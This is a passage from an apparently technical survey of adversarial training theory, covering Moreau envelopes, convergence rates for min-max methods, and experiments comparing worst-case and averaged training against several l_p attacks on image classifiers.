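### Why a small subgradient is a poor test

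For a smooth function, the length of the gradient is a good measure of how close a point is to stationary. The slope of $x^2$ is 0.02 at $x=0.01$ and shrinks to zero as $x$ does. The slope does not shrink this way near the kink in the worked example, where $g_1(x)=4(x-1)^2$ and $g_2(x)=(x+1)^2$ tie at $x=1/3$. Their slopes there are $-16/3$ and $8/3$, and zero lies between them, so $1/3$ is stationary. But at $x=1/3+0.01$ only $g_2$ attains the maximum, and the slope of $g$ is about 2.69. A hundred times closer to the tie, it is still about 2.67. A defender who trains until the slope falls below 0.1 will never stop unless a step happens to land exactly on $1/3$.

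The gap to the lowest possible loss is no better a measure, because descent can settle in a local minimum where the loss is higher. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges at the rate $O(k^{-1/4})$*, noted that neither quantity has to shrink as subgradient steps continue, and measured progress on a smoothed version of the objective instead. (The $k$ in their title counts steps, not attacks.)

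### The Moreau envelope

The Moreau envelope of $g$ with parameter $\tau$ is

$$g_\tau(x)=\min_{x'}\Big\{g(x')+\frac1{2\tau}\|x'-x\|^2\Big\}.$$

The minimising $x'$ is the proximal point of $x$, written $\hat x$. It has a low value of $g$ but is not too far from $x$. If $g$ is $L$-weakly convex and $\tau<1/L$, the penalty curves upwards more strongly than $g$ can curve downwards, so $x$ has exactly one proximal point. The envelope is then smooth, with gradient $(x-\hat x)/\tau$.

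In the worked example with $\tau=0.1$, the proximal point of $1/3+0.01$ is $1/3$, so the envelope's gradient there is $0.01/0.1=0.1$. At $1/3+0.0001$, a hundred times closer to the tie, the gradient is $0.001$. Every $x$ from 0 to 0.6 has the same proximal point, and on that range the envelope is the parabola $\tfrac{16}9+5(x-\tfrac13)^2$. The envelope has the same minimum value and minimiser as $g$, but no kink.

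At $\hat x$ the slope of the penalty must cancel a subgradient of $g$, so $(x-\hat x)/\tau$ is a subgradient of $g$ at $\hat x$. It is also the envelope's gradient at $x$. If its length is at most $\varepsilon$, then $\hat x$ lies within $\tau\varepsilon$ of $x$, $g$ has a subgradient at $\hat x$ of length at most $\varepsilon$, and the loss at $\hat x$ is no higher than at $x$. Fiez and colleagues take $\tau=1/(2\hat L)$, where $\hat L$ is the weak-convexity constant of $g$, and accept $x$ as a near-stationary point if the envelope's gradient there has length at most $\varepsilon$.

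### What near-stationarity leaves open

A near-stationary point need not be close to the global minimum or have a small loss. The function $(x^2-1)^2+x/2$ has stationary points at the bottom of its shallower valley and at the top of the ridge between its valleys. For the loss, suppose there is one attack, with loss $1/(1+e^{-x})$. At $x=10$ the slope is about 0.00005, so the point is near-stationary for most purposes, but the loss is almost 1, and the defender could bring it arbitrarily close to 0 by decreasing $x$ far enough.

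The guarantee also applies to the toolkit objective $g$, not the true worst case $\phi$. In the worked example, $g$ is stationary at $x=1/3$, but $\phi(x)=(x+2)^2$ has a slope of 4.67 there.

If the toolkit is good enough, near-stationarity does carry over. Suppose $\phi$ never exceeds $g$ by more than $\delta$, and both are $\hat L$-weakly convex. Adding the penalty $\hat L\|x'-x\|^2$ to each gives two strongly convex functions whose values differ by at most $\delta$. Their minimisers therefore lie within $\sqrt{2\delta/\hat L}$ of each other, and the two envelope gradients differ by at most $\sqrt{8\hat L\delta}$. Because this bound shrinks only with the square root of $\delta$, the toolkit must be very accurate. With $\hat L=5$, it must come within 0.00025 of the true worst case to guarantee a difference below 0.1.

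### Subgradient steps

The first method of Fiez and colleagues is close to ordinary adversarial training. At each step the defender draws fresh random seeds, runs all $k$ attack algorithms, and takes a step of size $\eta$ against the total gradient for the algorithm that caused the largest loss. After $S$ steps, the method returns one of the visited points at random.

Their first theorem assumes that $f$ lies between $-B$ and $B$. It uses two constants from the analysis of smooth attacks, $\hat L=L(1+G')^2+GL'$ for weak convexity and $\hat G=G(1+G')$ for the largest possible slope. If

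$$S\ \ge\ \frac{16\,B\hat L\hat G^2}{\varepsilon^4}$$

and $\eta=\sqrt{2B/(\hat L\hat G^2(S+1))}$, then the squared length of the envelope's gradient at the returned point is at most $\varepsilon^2$ on average. The chance that the length exceeds $2\varepsilon$ is therefore at most one in four.

With $B=G=L=G'=L'=1$, $\hat L$ is 5 and $\hat G$ is 2, so the bound is $320/\varepsilon^4$ steps, or 3.2 million at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by 16. Realistic constants make it much larger. If the attacker takes 40 steps of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$, where $\eta L=0.1$, and the other constants are 1, the general bounds on $G'$ and $L'$ give about 3.5 trillion defender steps. The bounds for a loss concave in $y$ give 600 million. The theorem shows that the number of steps grows polynomially as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but it can't be used to predict training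 times.

The proof, which comes from Davis and Drusvyatskiy, follows the envelope from one step to the next. Let $x_s$ be the current point, $\hat x$ its proximal point and $u$ the subgradient that the defender uses. The envelope at the next point is at most $g(\hat x)+\hat L\|x_s-\eta u-\hat x\|^2$, because $\hat x$ is one of the candidates in its minimum. Expanding the square gives the old envelope value, a term $-2\hat L\eta\langle u,x_s-\hat x\rangle$, and a term of at most $\hat L\hat G^2\eta^2$. Weak convexity implies that $\langle u,x_s-\hat x\rangle$ is at least $\hat L\|x_s-\hat x\|^2$, so the step points at least partly towards $\hat x$. Written in terms of the envelope's gradient, with $\tau=1/(2\hat L)$, the result is

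$$\mathbb E\,g_\tau(x_{s+1})\ \le\ \mathbb E\,g_\tau(x_s)-\frac\eta2\,\mathbb E\|\nabla g_\tau(x_s)\|^2+\hat L\hat G^2\eta^2.$$

The last term accounts for jumps across kinks and for random seeds. For the expected envelope to keep falling while its gradient is about $\varepsilon$, $\eta$ has to be of order $\varepsilon^2$. Each step then lowers the envelope by an amount of order $\varepsilon^4$. The total fall is at most $2B$, so the number of such steps is at most of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$.

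Summing this inequality over all steps gives a factor of 32 where the theorem has 16, so the printed number of steps appears to be half of what the argument requires, though its order of growth is unaffected.

The defender never has to compute the envelope, which appears only in the proof. Davis and Drusvyatskiy point out that $\varepsilon^{-4}$ is also the order of the usual guarantee for stochastic gradient descent on a *smooth* nonconvex function, so kinks do not worsen the order when gradients are noisy.

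### A proximal method for attacks without randomness

If none of the attacks uses randomness, the defender can compute every $g_i$ and its gradient exactly. Fiez and colleagues use this in a second method, which repeatedly moves to an approximate proximal point:

$$x_{s+1}\approx\arg\min_x\Big\{\max_{1\le i\le k}g_i(x)+\hat L\|x-x_s\|^2\Big\}.$$

The penalty makes this inner problem strongly convex, so the defender can solve it to high accuracy. The method stops when the inner problem's value is no longer clearly below $g(x_s)$. Strong convexity then implies that $x_s$ is close to its proximal point and therefore near-stationary.

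Until the method stops, every step lowers $g$ by at least a fixed amount of order $\varepsilon^2/\hat L$. Since $g$ can fall by at most $2B$, the number of outer steps is of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$. In the second theorem of Fiez and colleagues, the number is $200\bigl(\hat L+kG(1+G')\bigr)B/\varepsilon^2$. With two attacks and all the other constants equal to 1, this gives 180,000 outer steps at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

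The total work depends on how the defender solves the inner problem. With a gradient-based solver, the total is on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. With a cutting-plane solver, which repeatedly discards regions that cannot contain the solution, it is $\varepsilon^{-2}$ times a polynomial in $k$, again up to logarithmic factors. This second rate depends on the number of attacks but not on the number of network weights, as one would expect from a search over the $k$ attack weights $\lambda$. The cutting-plane solver is therefore attractive when there are few attacks, but with many attacks the polynomial factor could outweigh the saving.

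The method still works with randomised attacks, but the speed advantage disappears. The defender sees only noisy samples of the objective, and Fiez and colleagues know of no way to solve the inner problem accurately enough with fewer than order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples. With $\varepsilon^{-2}$ outer steps, the total is again $\varepsilon^{-4}$. A defender could remove the randomness by fixing each attack's starting point, but would train only against those starting points. Large data sets cause a similar difficulty, because an exact gradient requires a pass over all the data.

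### Training without limit cycles

A limit cycle is a closed loop that training approaches and then repeats indefinitely, like the loop that ordinary gradient steps follow on the Dirac-GAN. Fiez and colleagues prove that their methods avoid limit cycles. The proximal method cannot return to an earlier point because $g$ falls at every step until the method stops.

For subgradient steps, the claim holds only down to a certain scale. If two attacks have losses $x$ and $-x$, then $g(x)=|x|$. With a constant step size of 0.1, a defender starting at $x=0.05$ alternates between $-0.05$ and $0.05$ forever. This cycle is harmless because it stays within one step's length of the minimum, and a smaller step size makes it smaller. The inequality for the envelope rules out large cycles, on which the envelope's gradient stays well above the level set by $\eta$.

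### Adjusting the weights alongside the model

Before each update of $x$, both methods find the worst attack or solve a small problem over all the attacks. Alternatively, we can treat the attack weights $\lambda$ as a second player and update both players in small steps. The defender takes gradient steps to reduce $\sum_i\lambda_ig_i(x)$, while the weights shift towards attacks with larger losses. If the losses are $x$ and $-x$, the weighted sum is $wx$, where $w=\lambda_1-\lambda_2$. This is the game $xy$ again, in which simultaneous gradient steps spiral outwards.

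Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Single-Loop Smoothed Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems*, stabilise these steps with an anchor $z$ that follows $x$ slowly. For the toolkit objective, one round of their method is

$$
\begin{aligned}
x&\leftarrow x-c\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla g_i(x)+p\,(x-z)\Big),\\
\lambda&\leftarrow\Pi_{\Delta_k}\big(\lambda+\alpha\,(g_1(x),\dots,g_k(x))\big),\\
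z&\leftarrow z+\beta\,(x-z),
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\Pi_{\Delta_k}$ is the projection onto the simplex. If $\beta=1$, the anchor is always at $x$ and the method reduces to ordinary descent-ascent.

In the game $wx$, the anchor replaces the loss with $wx+\tfrac p2(x-z)^2$. For a fixed $z$, the defender's best reply is $x=z-w/p$, and substituting it leaves $wz-w^2/(2p)$ to maximise over $w$. This function is strongly concave and peaks at $w=pz$, so if $pz$ is between -1 and 1, the weights settle there instead of overshooting, and $x$ goes to 0, the minimum of $|x|$.

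For a maximum of finitely many smooth functions, smoothed descent-ascent needs order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rounds if the training points stay in a bounded region and strict complementarity holds, meaning that at every stationary solution, any attack with zero weight causes strictly less loss than the worst attack. The worked example satisfies strict complementarity because both attacks tie at $x=1/3$ and have positive weights ($1/3$ and $2/3$). A weaker condition on the gradients of the tied losses is also enough. If neither holds, the guarantee weakens to order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rounds.

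Zhang, Xiao and colleagues describe strict complementarity as mild and show that it holds with probability 1 for some problems with random data. It may fail for toolkits, however. Two versions of gradient ascent often climb to the same peak, and if they return the same best reply at the solution, their losses and gradients are equal there. The solution can then put all the weight on one and none on the other, which violates both strict complementarity and the weaker condition. Deleting exact duplicates from the list helps, but the defender cannot know beforehand which attacks will coincide at the solution.

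Li, Zhu and So (2023), in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization*, extended the anchor idea to losses that are convex functions of smooth ones, such as the absolute error of a smooth network. They obtained order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for a finite maximum under their own regularity conditions, but each round requires solving a strongly convex problem. If the network contains ReLUs, the loss generally falls outside this class, for the same reason that it fails to be weakly convex.

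### Two meanings of "stationary"

The rates for smoothed descent-ascent use a different measure of accuracy from those of Fiez and colleagues. Near-stationarity in the sense of the Moreau envelope is called *optimisation stationarity* and involves only $x$. *Game stationarity* involves the pair $(x,\lambda)$ and requires that the weighted gradient $\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla g_i(x)$ be small and that no small change in the weights within the simplex can increase $\sum_i\lambda_i g_i(x)$ by much.

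Game-stationarity and the envelope's gradient can give very different results at the same point. Let the losses be $g_1=0.1x$ and $g_2=-0.1x$, and take $x=0.05$ with equal weights. The weighted gradient is zero. The losses are 0.005 and $-0.005$, so changing the weights can increase the weighted loss only slightly, and the pair of $x$ and weights is game-stationary to an accuracy of 0.007. But the maximum $g(x)=0.1|x|$ has its minimum at 0, and with $\tau=1/2$ the envelope's gradient at $x$ is $0.05/0.5=0.1$, about fourteen times 0.007.

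In general, a pair that is game-stationary to accuracy $\varepsilon$ is guaranteed to be optimisation-stationary only to order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Small differences between the losses can leave a shortfall of order $\varepsilon$ in the maximisation, which leads to a square root as $\delta$ did above. A rate of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for game stationarity therefore directly implies only $\varepsilon^{-4}$ for optimisation stationarity. A separate analysis may give a better rate, as it does for Li and colleagues, whose $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rate covers both measures.

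Optimisation stationarity is more relevant for a defender who deploys $x$ and lets the attacker choose afterwards. The final training weights don't matter in that case. Game stationarity is easier to check in practice, because the defender can use the losses and gradients without solving a proximal problem.

### The best possible rates

Zhang, Xu and So (2026), in *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity*, settled both rates for smooth problems that are nonconvex in $x$ and concave in $y$. Their method also uses a moving anchor, adds momentum for the attacker, and evaluates at most three gradients per round. It needs order $\varepsilon^{-3}$ gradient evaluations for optimisation stationarity and order $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ for game stationarity. They also constructed problems on which no method can do better if it starts from zero and changes only coordinates that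 earlier gradients or projections have revealed, as most gradient methods do.

The hard problem for optimisation stationarity is a long chain of coordinates. Each gradient evaluation reveals at most the next coordinate, and the norm of the envelope's gradient stays above $\varepsilon$ until the last coordinate appears. When the smoothness constant, the size of the attacker's set and the possible fall in loss all equal 1, reaching accuracy 0.001 takes at least 40,612 gradient evaluations, and reaching 0.0005 takes at least 318,699.

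The upper bounds apply to the toolkit objective when the attacks are deterministic, because $\sum_i\lambda_ig_i(x)$ is smooth and concave in $\lambda$. The lower bounds do not apply to a toolkit of fixed size. In the hard problem, the number of coordinates in the attacker's $y$ grows as the target accuracy tightens, from 39,050 at the first accuracy to 312,450 at the second. The loss is also quadratic in $y$, whereas the toolkit's is linear in $\lambda$. The cutting-plane rate, a polynomial in $k$ times $\varepsilon^{-2}$, therefore does not contradict the lower bound of $\varepsilon^{-3}$.

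For a fixed list, order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ seems to be the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors, because even a single smooth nonconvex loss can require it. In 2023 Li and colleagues called the best rate for a maximum of functions an open question, and how the work must grow with $k$ still seems to be unknown.

| Method | Noise in gradients | Kind of stationarity | Order of work |
|---|---|---|---|
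| Subgradient steps on the worst attack | yes | optimisation | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ |
| Proximal method, gradient-based solver | no | optimisation | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ |
| Proximal method, cutting planes | no | optimisation | $\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
| Smoothed descent-ascent, strict complementarity | no | game | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
| Smoothed descent-ascent, in general | no | game | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ |
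| Anchor with momentum (2026) | no | optimisation | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ |
| Anchor with momentum (2026) | no | game | $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ |

With noisy gradients, the rates depend on whether the defender takes the maximum before or after averaging. *Single-Loop Stochastic Projected Damped Extragradient Methods for Nonconvex–(Strongly) Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats an attacker who maximises an *average* loss that the defender can only sample. Its methods need order $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples for optimisation stationarity, and order $\varepsilon^{-5}$ for game stationarity, or $\varepsilon^{-9/2}$ with a technique that reuses earlier gradients to reduce noise. The subgradient method needs only $\varepsilon^{-4}$ because its objective is a mean of maxima. For each seed, the defender can see which attack gives the highest loss, and that attack's gradient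 is correct on average. In a maximum of means, the attack with the highest loss on a small sample may not have the highest average loss, so its gradient is biased. Ignoring constants, $\varepsilon^{-6}$ is 100 times $\varepsilon^{-4}$ at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

### Looking for local solutions without a toolkit

All these rates depend on replacing the search over $y$ with a maximum over a short list. Other researchers kept the original game and looked for a weaker kind of solution, the local minimax point. This is a pair $(x,y)$ in which $y$ is a local maximum for the attacker, and $x$ is a local minimum for the defender when the attacker may adjust $y$ only slightly in response. Such points may not exist. Let $f(x,y)=y^2-2xy$, with both players choosing from $[-1,1]$. The loss curves upwards in $y$, so the attacker's local maxima can only be at $y=1$ and $y=-1$. If the attacker chooses $y=1$,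 the defender lowers the loss by raising $x$ to 1. But at $x=1$ the loss is $(y-1)^2-1$, so $y=1$ is now the attacker's worst choice. The same happens at $y=-1$ when the defender lowers $x$ to $-1$, so there is no local minimax point.

When the attacker can choose freely, the game has a solution at $x=0$, where the true worst case, $1+2|x|$, is lowest and the replies $1$ and $-1$ tie. A definition that follows a single reply misses this point because the worst case has a kink there. A toolkit with the constant replies $1$ and $-1$ finds it, with equal weight on each.

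Even when a local solution exists, finding it can be intractable. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2021) proves that, in games with linear constraints, finding an approximate local solution is PPAD-complete when the approximation is loose enough that a solution always exists. This makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in general games, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

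*Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium* (Mangoubi and Vishnoi, 2021) avoids both problems by restricting the attacker's search. The attacker can move from $y$ only along paths on which the loss keeps rising. At a greedy adversarial equilibrium, $y$ approximately locally maximises the loss, and $x$ approximately locally minimises a smoothed version of the highest loss that such paths can reach. If $f$ is bounded and smooth enough, an equilibrium exists and an algorithm can find one in polynomial time.

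Fiez and colleagues regard this as the closest work to their own, because both limit the attacker's computing power. The greedy attacker can follow any uphill path, so the defender need not specify an algorithm in advance, but the attacker cannot restart from another point. With a toolkit, the attacker can use algorithms that restart, but only if they are on the list. If either attacker misses a higher peak, the true worst case can be much larger than the defender's estimate.

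### Covering the attacker's choices with samples

If $y$ has few coordinates, the defender can avoid missing such peaks by spreading sample replies $y_1,\dots,y_N$ over the whole allowed set. Let $\beta$ be the largest distance from any allowed reply to the nearest sample. The maximum of $f(x,y_j)$ over the samples then falls short of the true worst case by at most a multiple of $\beta$. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems*, reduced the shortfall to order $\beta^2$ without adding samples. They replaced $f(x,y_j)$ with

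$$q(x,y_j)=f(x,y_j)+\max_z\Big\{\langle\nabla_yf(x,y_j),z-y_j\rangle-\frac M2\|z-y_j\|^2\Big\},$$

where $z$ ranges over the allowed replies and $M$ is larger than the smoothness constant of $f$. The extra term is an increase in loss that the attacker is certain to get from one projected ascent step of size $1/M$. The true worst case is therefore at least $q(x,y_j)$. It exceeds the largest of these values by at most $M\beta^2$, because some sample lies within $\beta$ of the best reply and the quadratic estimate is accurate at that distance. To reach an error of about 0.01 in three dimensions, leaving constants aside, this takes around a thousand samples instead of a million.

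The samples define a toolkit of $N$ one-step attacks, one from each starting point. The actual loss after such a step is at least $q(x,y_j)$ and at most the true worst case, so the toolkit objective has the same error bound. Using $q$ instead of the actual loss also removes the kinks that projection causes. In the earlier projection example, $f=xy$ with a start at $y=0$, the actual loss has a kink at $x=2$ when $M=2$. At that point $q$ changes from $x^2/4$ to $x-1$, but its slope is 1 on both sides.

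The maximum over samples still has kinks, which Luo and colleagues smooth by replacing the maximum with $\mu\log\sum_j e^{q(x,y_j)/\mu}$. This exceeds the maximum by at most $\mu\log N$, or about 0.07 for a thousand samples and $\mu=0.01$. A smaller $\mu$ makes the approximation more accurate but also makes its slope change faster, which requires shorter steps. The method therefore lowers $\mu$ gradually while adding samples.

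At the end, some weighted average of the gradients of all the *nearly* tied samples has length at most $\varepsilon$, apart from any term needed to keep $x$ inside its allowed set. This test also works near kinks. In the worked example, the losses at $x=1/3+0.01$ differ by 0.08, so with a tolerance of 0.1 both gradients count, and a weighted average of them is zero. As the samples become denser and the tolerance goes to zero, any point that the results approach is stationary for the true worst case with probability 1, a guarantee that no fixed toolkit gives in general.

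In experiments on a toy problem and on logistic regression with two small data sets, the method gave lower average worst-case test losses than plain sampling. But covering the allowed set becomes impossible as the number of coordinates grows. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so trying even two values per pixel would require about $10^{236}$ samples.

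## Is it better to train on the worst of several attacks or on their average?

Sampling can't cover every possible change to an image, so defenders of image classifiers train against a short list of attacks. The most studied list has three attacks, which differ in how they measure the size of a change. For each image, the defender can train on whichever attack does the most damage, or on all of them equally. Experimental results conflict on which works better, partly because the training attacks often miss the most damaging changes.

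### Three ways to measure a small change

Let $\delta$ be a change to an image. Its $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel value, its $\ell_2$ norm is its Euclidean length, and its $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values. Each norm, together with a maximum size called the radius, defines a set of allowed changes.

On MNIST the usual radii are 0.3 for $\ell_\infty$, 2 for $\ell_2$ and 10 for $\ell_1$. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can shift all 784 pixels by 0.3. That change has $\ell_2$ norm 8.4 and $\ell_1$ norm 235, so it exceeds the other two limits. An $\ell_1$ attack can turn ten black pixels white and an $\ell_2$ attack can turn four, but this changes each of those pixels by 1, which exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

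Each norm also has its own steepest step. If the loss has slopes $(3,-1)$ in two pixels, a step of size 1 is $(1,-1)$ for $\ell_\infty$, about $(0.95,-0.32)$ for $\ell_2$, and $(1,0)$ for $\ell_1$. Because the $\ell_1$ step changes only one pixel, it makes slow progress. Tramèr and Boneh replaced it with a step that changes a chosen percentage of the pixels at once, picking those with the steepest slopes.

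A linear classifier shows why defending against one of the three attacks can increase vulnerability to another. Suppose it scores an image by a weighted sum of its 3,072 CIFAR-10 values, with a weight vector of length 1. The usual attack radii are 0.03 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$. If the weights are spread evenly, these attacks can shift the score by 1.66, 0.5 and 0.22 respectively. If all the weight is on one value, they can shift it by 0.03, 0.5 and up to 1, the full brightness range. Concentrating the weights therefore makes the classifier less vulnerable to $\ell_\infty$ attacks but more vulnerable to $\ell_1$ attacks.

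### A trade-off that no training method can avoid

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data no classifier can resist both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks. In their example the label is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it. A small $\ell_\infty$ change can reverse the correlation of all the weak features, and an $\ell_1$ change of size 2 can flip the strong feature.

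Suppose one attack flips the weak features of an example labelled $+1$, and another flips the strong feature of an example labelled $-1$. Both examples now have a strong feature drawn from the $+1$ distribution and weak features drawn from the $-1$ distribution. The classifier cannot distinguish them, so any answer it gives is wrong for one of them. Its accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to exactly 1, and its average error is at least one half, no better than always guessing the same label. A similar result holds for $\ell_\infty$ changes combined with small rotations and shifts, with a bound that approaches one half as the number of allowed positions grows.

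Tramèr and Boneh point out that such distributions are much simpler than real data. Experiments are needed to find out whether the same choice is unavoidable with photographs.

### MAX and AVG

They compared two training methods. In both, the defender runs every attack $A_1,\dots,A_k$ on each image in the batch.

- **MAX**, the mean-of-maxima strategy mentioned earlier, takes the training gradient only from the altered image with the largest loss.
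- **AVG** takes the gradient from all $k$ altered images and averages them.

The table shows the percentage of 1,000 MNIST test images that a small convolutional network classifies correctly. The last column counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack of every kind.

| Trained against | Unaltered | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
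| nothing | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| $\ell_1$ | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| $\ell_2$ | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| AVG | 97.3 | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| MAX | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

Both methods did far better against the combination of all three attacks than any network trained on just one. But a single network that matched each specialist on the attack that specialist was trained against might reach 71.8% against the combination, and MAX fell 19 points short of that.

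On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained wide residual networks against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255 and $\ell_1$ changes of up to 2000/255. Without a defence, accuracy was 95.7% on unaltered images and 0% under either attack. The specialists, each trained and tested on one attack, reached 71.0% against $\ell_\infty$ and 66.2% against $\ell_1$. Training on the average of the attacks (AVG) gave 64.1% against $\ell_\infty$, 60.8% against $\ell_1$ and 59.4% against both together. Training on the worst attack (MAX) gave 65.7%, 62.5% and 61.1%.

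MAX also scored slightly higher when the two attacks were $\ell_\infty$ changes and rotations, by 83.8% to 82.9% on MNIST and 65.7% to 65.2% on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 test images, sampling error alone is about 1.5 points per figure, so these experiments don't show which method is better.

Two details suggest that the shortfall against the specialists is partly a failure of training. First, the CIFAR-10 networks classified 100% of their training images correctly, so they had enough capacity for those images, but the robustness did not carry over to new ones. Second, AVG training did not produce an easy solution that exists for rotations. A rotated CIFAR-10 image has areas at its edges that are filled in with black, so a classifier could reach the best possible average accuracy by sending images with such areas to the rotation specialist and the rest to the $\ell_\infty$ specialist.

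Mixed attacks roughly followed the pattern that Tramèr and Boneh proved for linear classifiers. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ changes with rotations lowered the accuracy of the MAX networks from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ with $\ell_1$ changes lowered it only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

### Why the MNIST networks looked safer than they were

Gradient masking also contributes to the MNIST result: attacks fail because the gradients give them no useful information. Tramèr and Boneh traced the masking to the first layer of the network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which had learned thresholds of the form $\max(0,a(v-0.3))$, where $v$ is a pixel's brightness. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an $\ell_\infty$ attack can raise them only to 0.3, so the output of these thresholds stays at zero.

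An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attack can raise a few pixels well above 0.3 and switch the units on. But at $v=0$ the slope is zero, so the gradient doesn't show which pixels to raise. The network kept 78.1% accuracy under gradient ascent with the $\ell_2$ limit, but 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's decisions.

The network trained against $\ell_2$ attacks scored 74.7% under the same gradient ascent, less than the $\ell_\infty$ network. Learning thresholds would therefore have lowered its training loss further. Because training reached a worse minimum of its objective instead, the network was much more robust, with 71.8% accuracy against all the $\ell_2$ attacks.

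AVG and MAX both include an $\ell_\infty$ attack, and both learned thresholds. As in the earlier one-dimensional example, the defender lowered the toolkit objective by moving to a point where the listed attacks work badly. If every attack on the list misses the damaging change, neither the maximum nor the average can fix this. Tramèr and Boneh suggested adding gradient-free attacks to training, which would take much more computation.

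### Choosing the worst step instead of the worst attack

In MAX, each attack runs to the end without using what the others have found. Maini, Wong and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, proposed comparing them at every step. Their multi steepest descent, or MSD, works as follows:

1. Start with $\delta=0$.
2. From the current $\delta$, take one steepest step for each norm and project each result back into that norm's allowed set.
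3. Compute the loss at the $k$ resulting points and keep the point with the highest loss as the new $\delta$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of steps, then train on the final $\delta$.

MSD can start with an $\ell_\infty$ step and continue with an $\ell_1$ step, which none of the separate attacks can do. It is a single attack algorithm that takes a maximum within each step, so the defender's objective is no longer a maximum over finished attacks.

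Maini and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the usual radii for all three norms. They tested on 1,000 images with a broad set of gradient and gradient-free attacks, restarting most of them ten times. The following table gives their results and those of a fourth method, learned weights, which a different group tested in the same setting.

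| Data and method | Unaltered | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ only | 99.1 | 90.3 | 13.6 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| MNIST, MAX | 98.6 | 51.0 | 61.9 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| MNIST, AVG | 99.1 | 65.2 | 60.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| MNIST, MSD | 98.3 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 58.4 |
| MNIST, learned weights | 98.3 | 76.1 | 70.2 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
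| CIFAR-10, MAX | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| CIFAR-10, AVG | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| CIFAR-10, MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |
| CIFAR-10, learned weights | 81.5 | 49.2 | 68.0 | 50.0 | 48.7 |

Training on the worst attack (MAX) beat training on the average over attacks (AVG) on MNIST but lost to it on CIFAR-10. Multi steepest descent (MSD) beat both on both datasets. Its MNIST network also had fewer threshold units than the other two, which is consistent with its better results against gradient-free attacks.

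MAX and AVG needed several manual adjustments to reach even these results. On MNIST, Maini and colleagues stopped MAX after four passes over the data because longer training biased it towards $\ell_\infty$ robustness, and they trained AVG with an enlarged $\ell_1$ radius. On CIFAR-10, they reduced the $\ell_2$ radius for both. In their search over MNIST settings, only 10% of the MAX runs exceeded 40% accuracy against the combined attacks, while about 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50%. This is good evidence that MSD is easier to tune. Its advantage in accuracy depends more on the setting. On Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 task, MSD reached 63.2% and MAX 61.1%.

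### Learning how much each attack should count

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2021), used the attack weights $\lambda$ introduced earlier, with the same penalty. For each batch, their method AMPGD alternates between two updates. The defender takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. Then the attacker takes several steps that improve the perturbations and, at the same time, shift weight towards the attacks with larger losses:

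$$\lambda\leftarrow\Pi_{\Delta_k}\Big(\lambda+\beta\big[(\ell_1,\dots,\ell_k)-\gamma(\lambda-\tfrac1k\mathbf 1)\big]\Big),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the current loss under attack $i$, $\beta$ is a step size and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose three attacks cause losses of 2, 1.8 and 0.5, and $\gamma=1$. Their weights settle at 0.6, 0.4 and 0. MAX would train only on the first attack, although the second is nearly as damaging. AVG would weight all three equally, although the third is much less damaging.

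AMPGD improved on MSD by 5.7 points on MNIST and 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 against all three kinds of attack together. Under AutoAttack, the CIFAR-10 figures were 46.2% for AMPGD, 44.1% for MSD, 40.4% for AVG and 30.8% for MAX. AMPGD took about 15% longer to train than MAX or AVG. As intended, it gave the $\ell_2$ attack more weight as that attack's allowed radius grew from 1 to 4 in a test with two attacks on MNIST.

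### When one attack supplies every gradient

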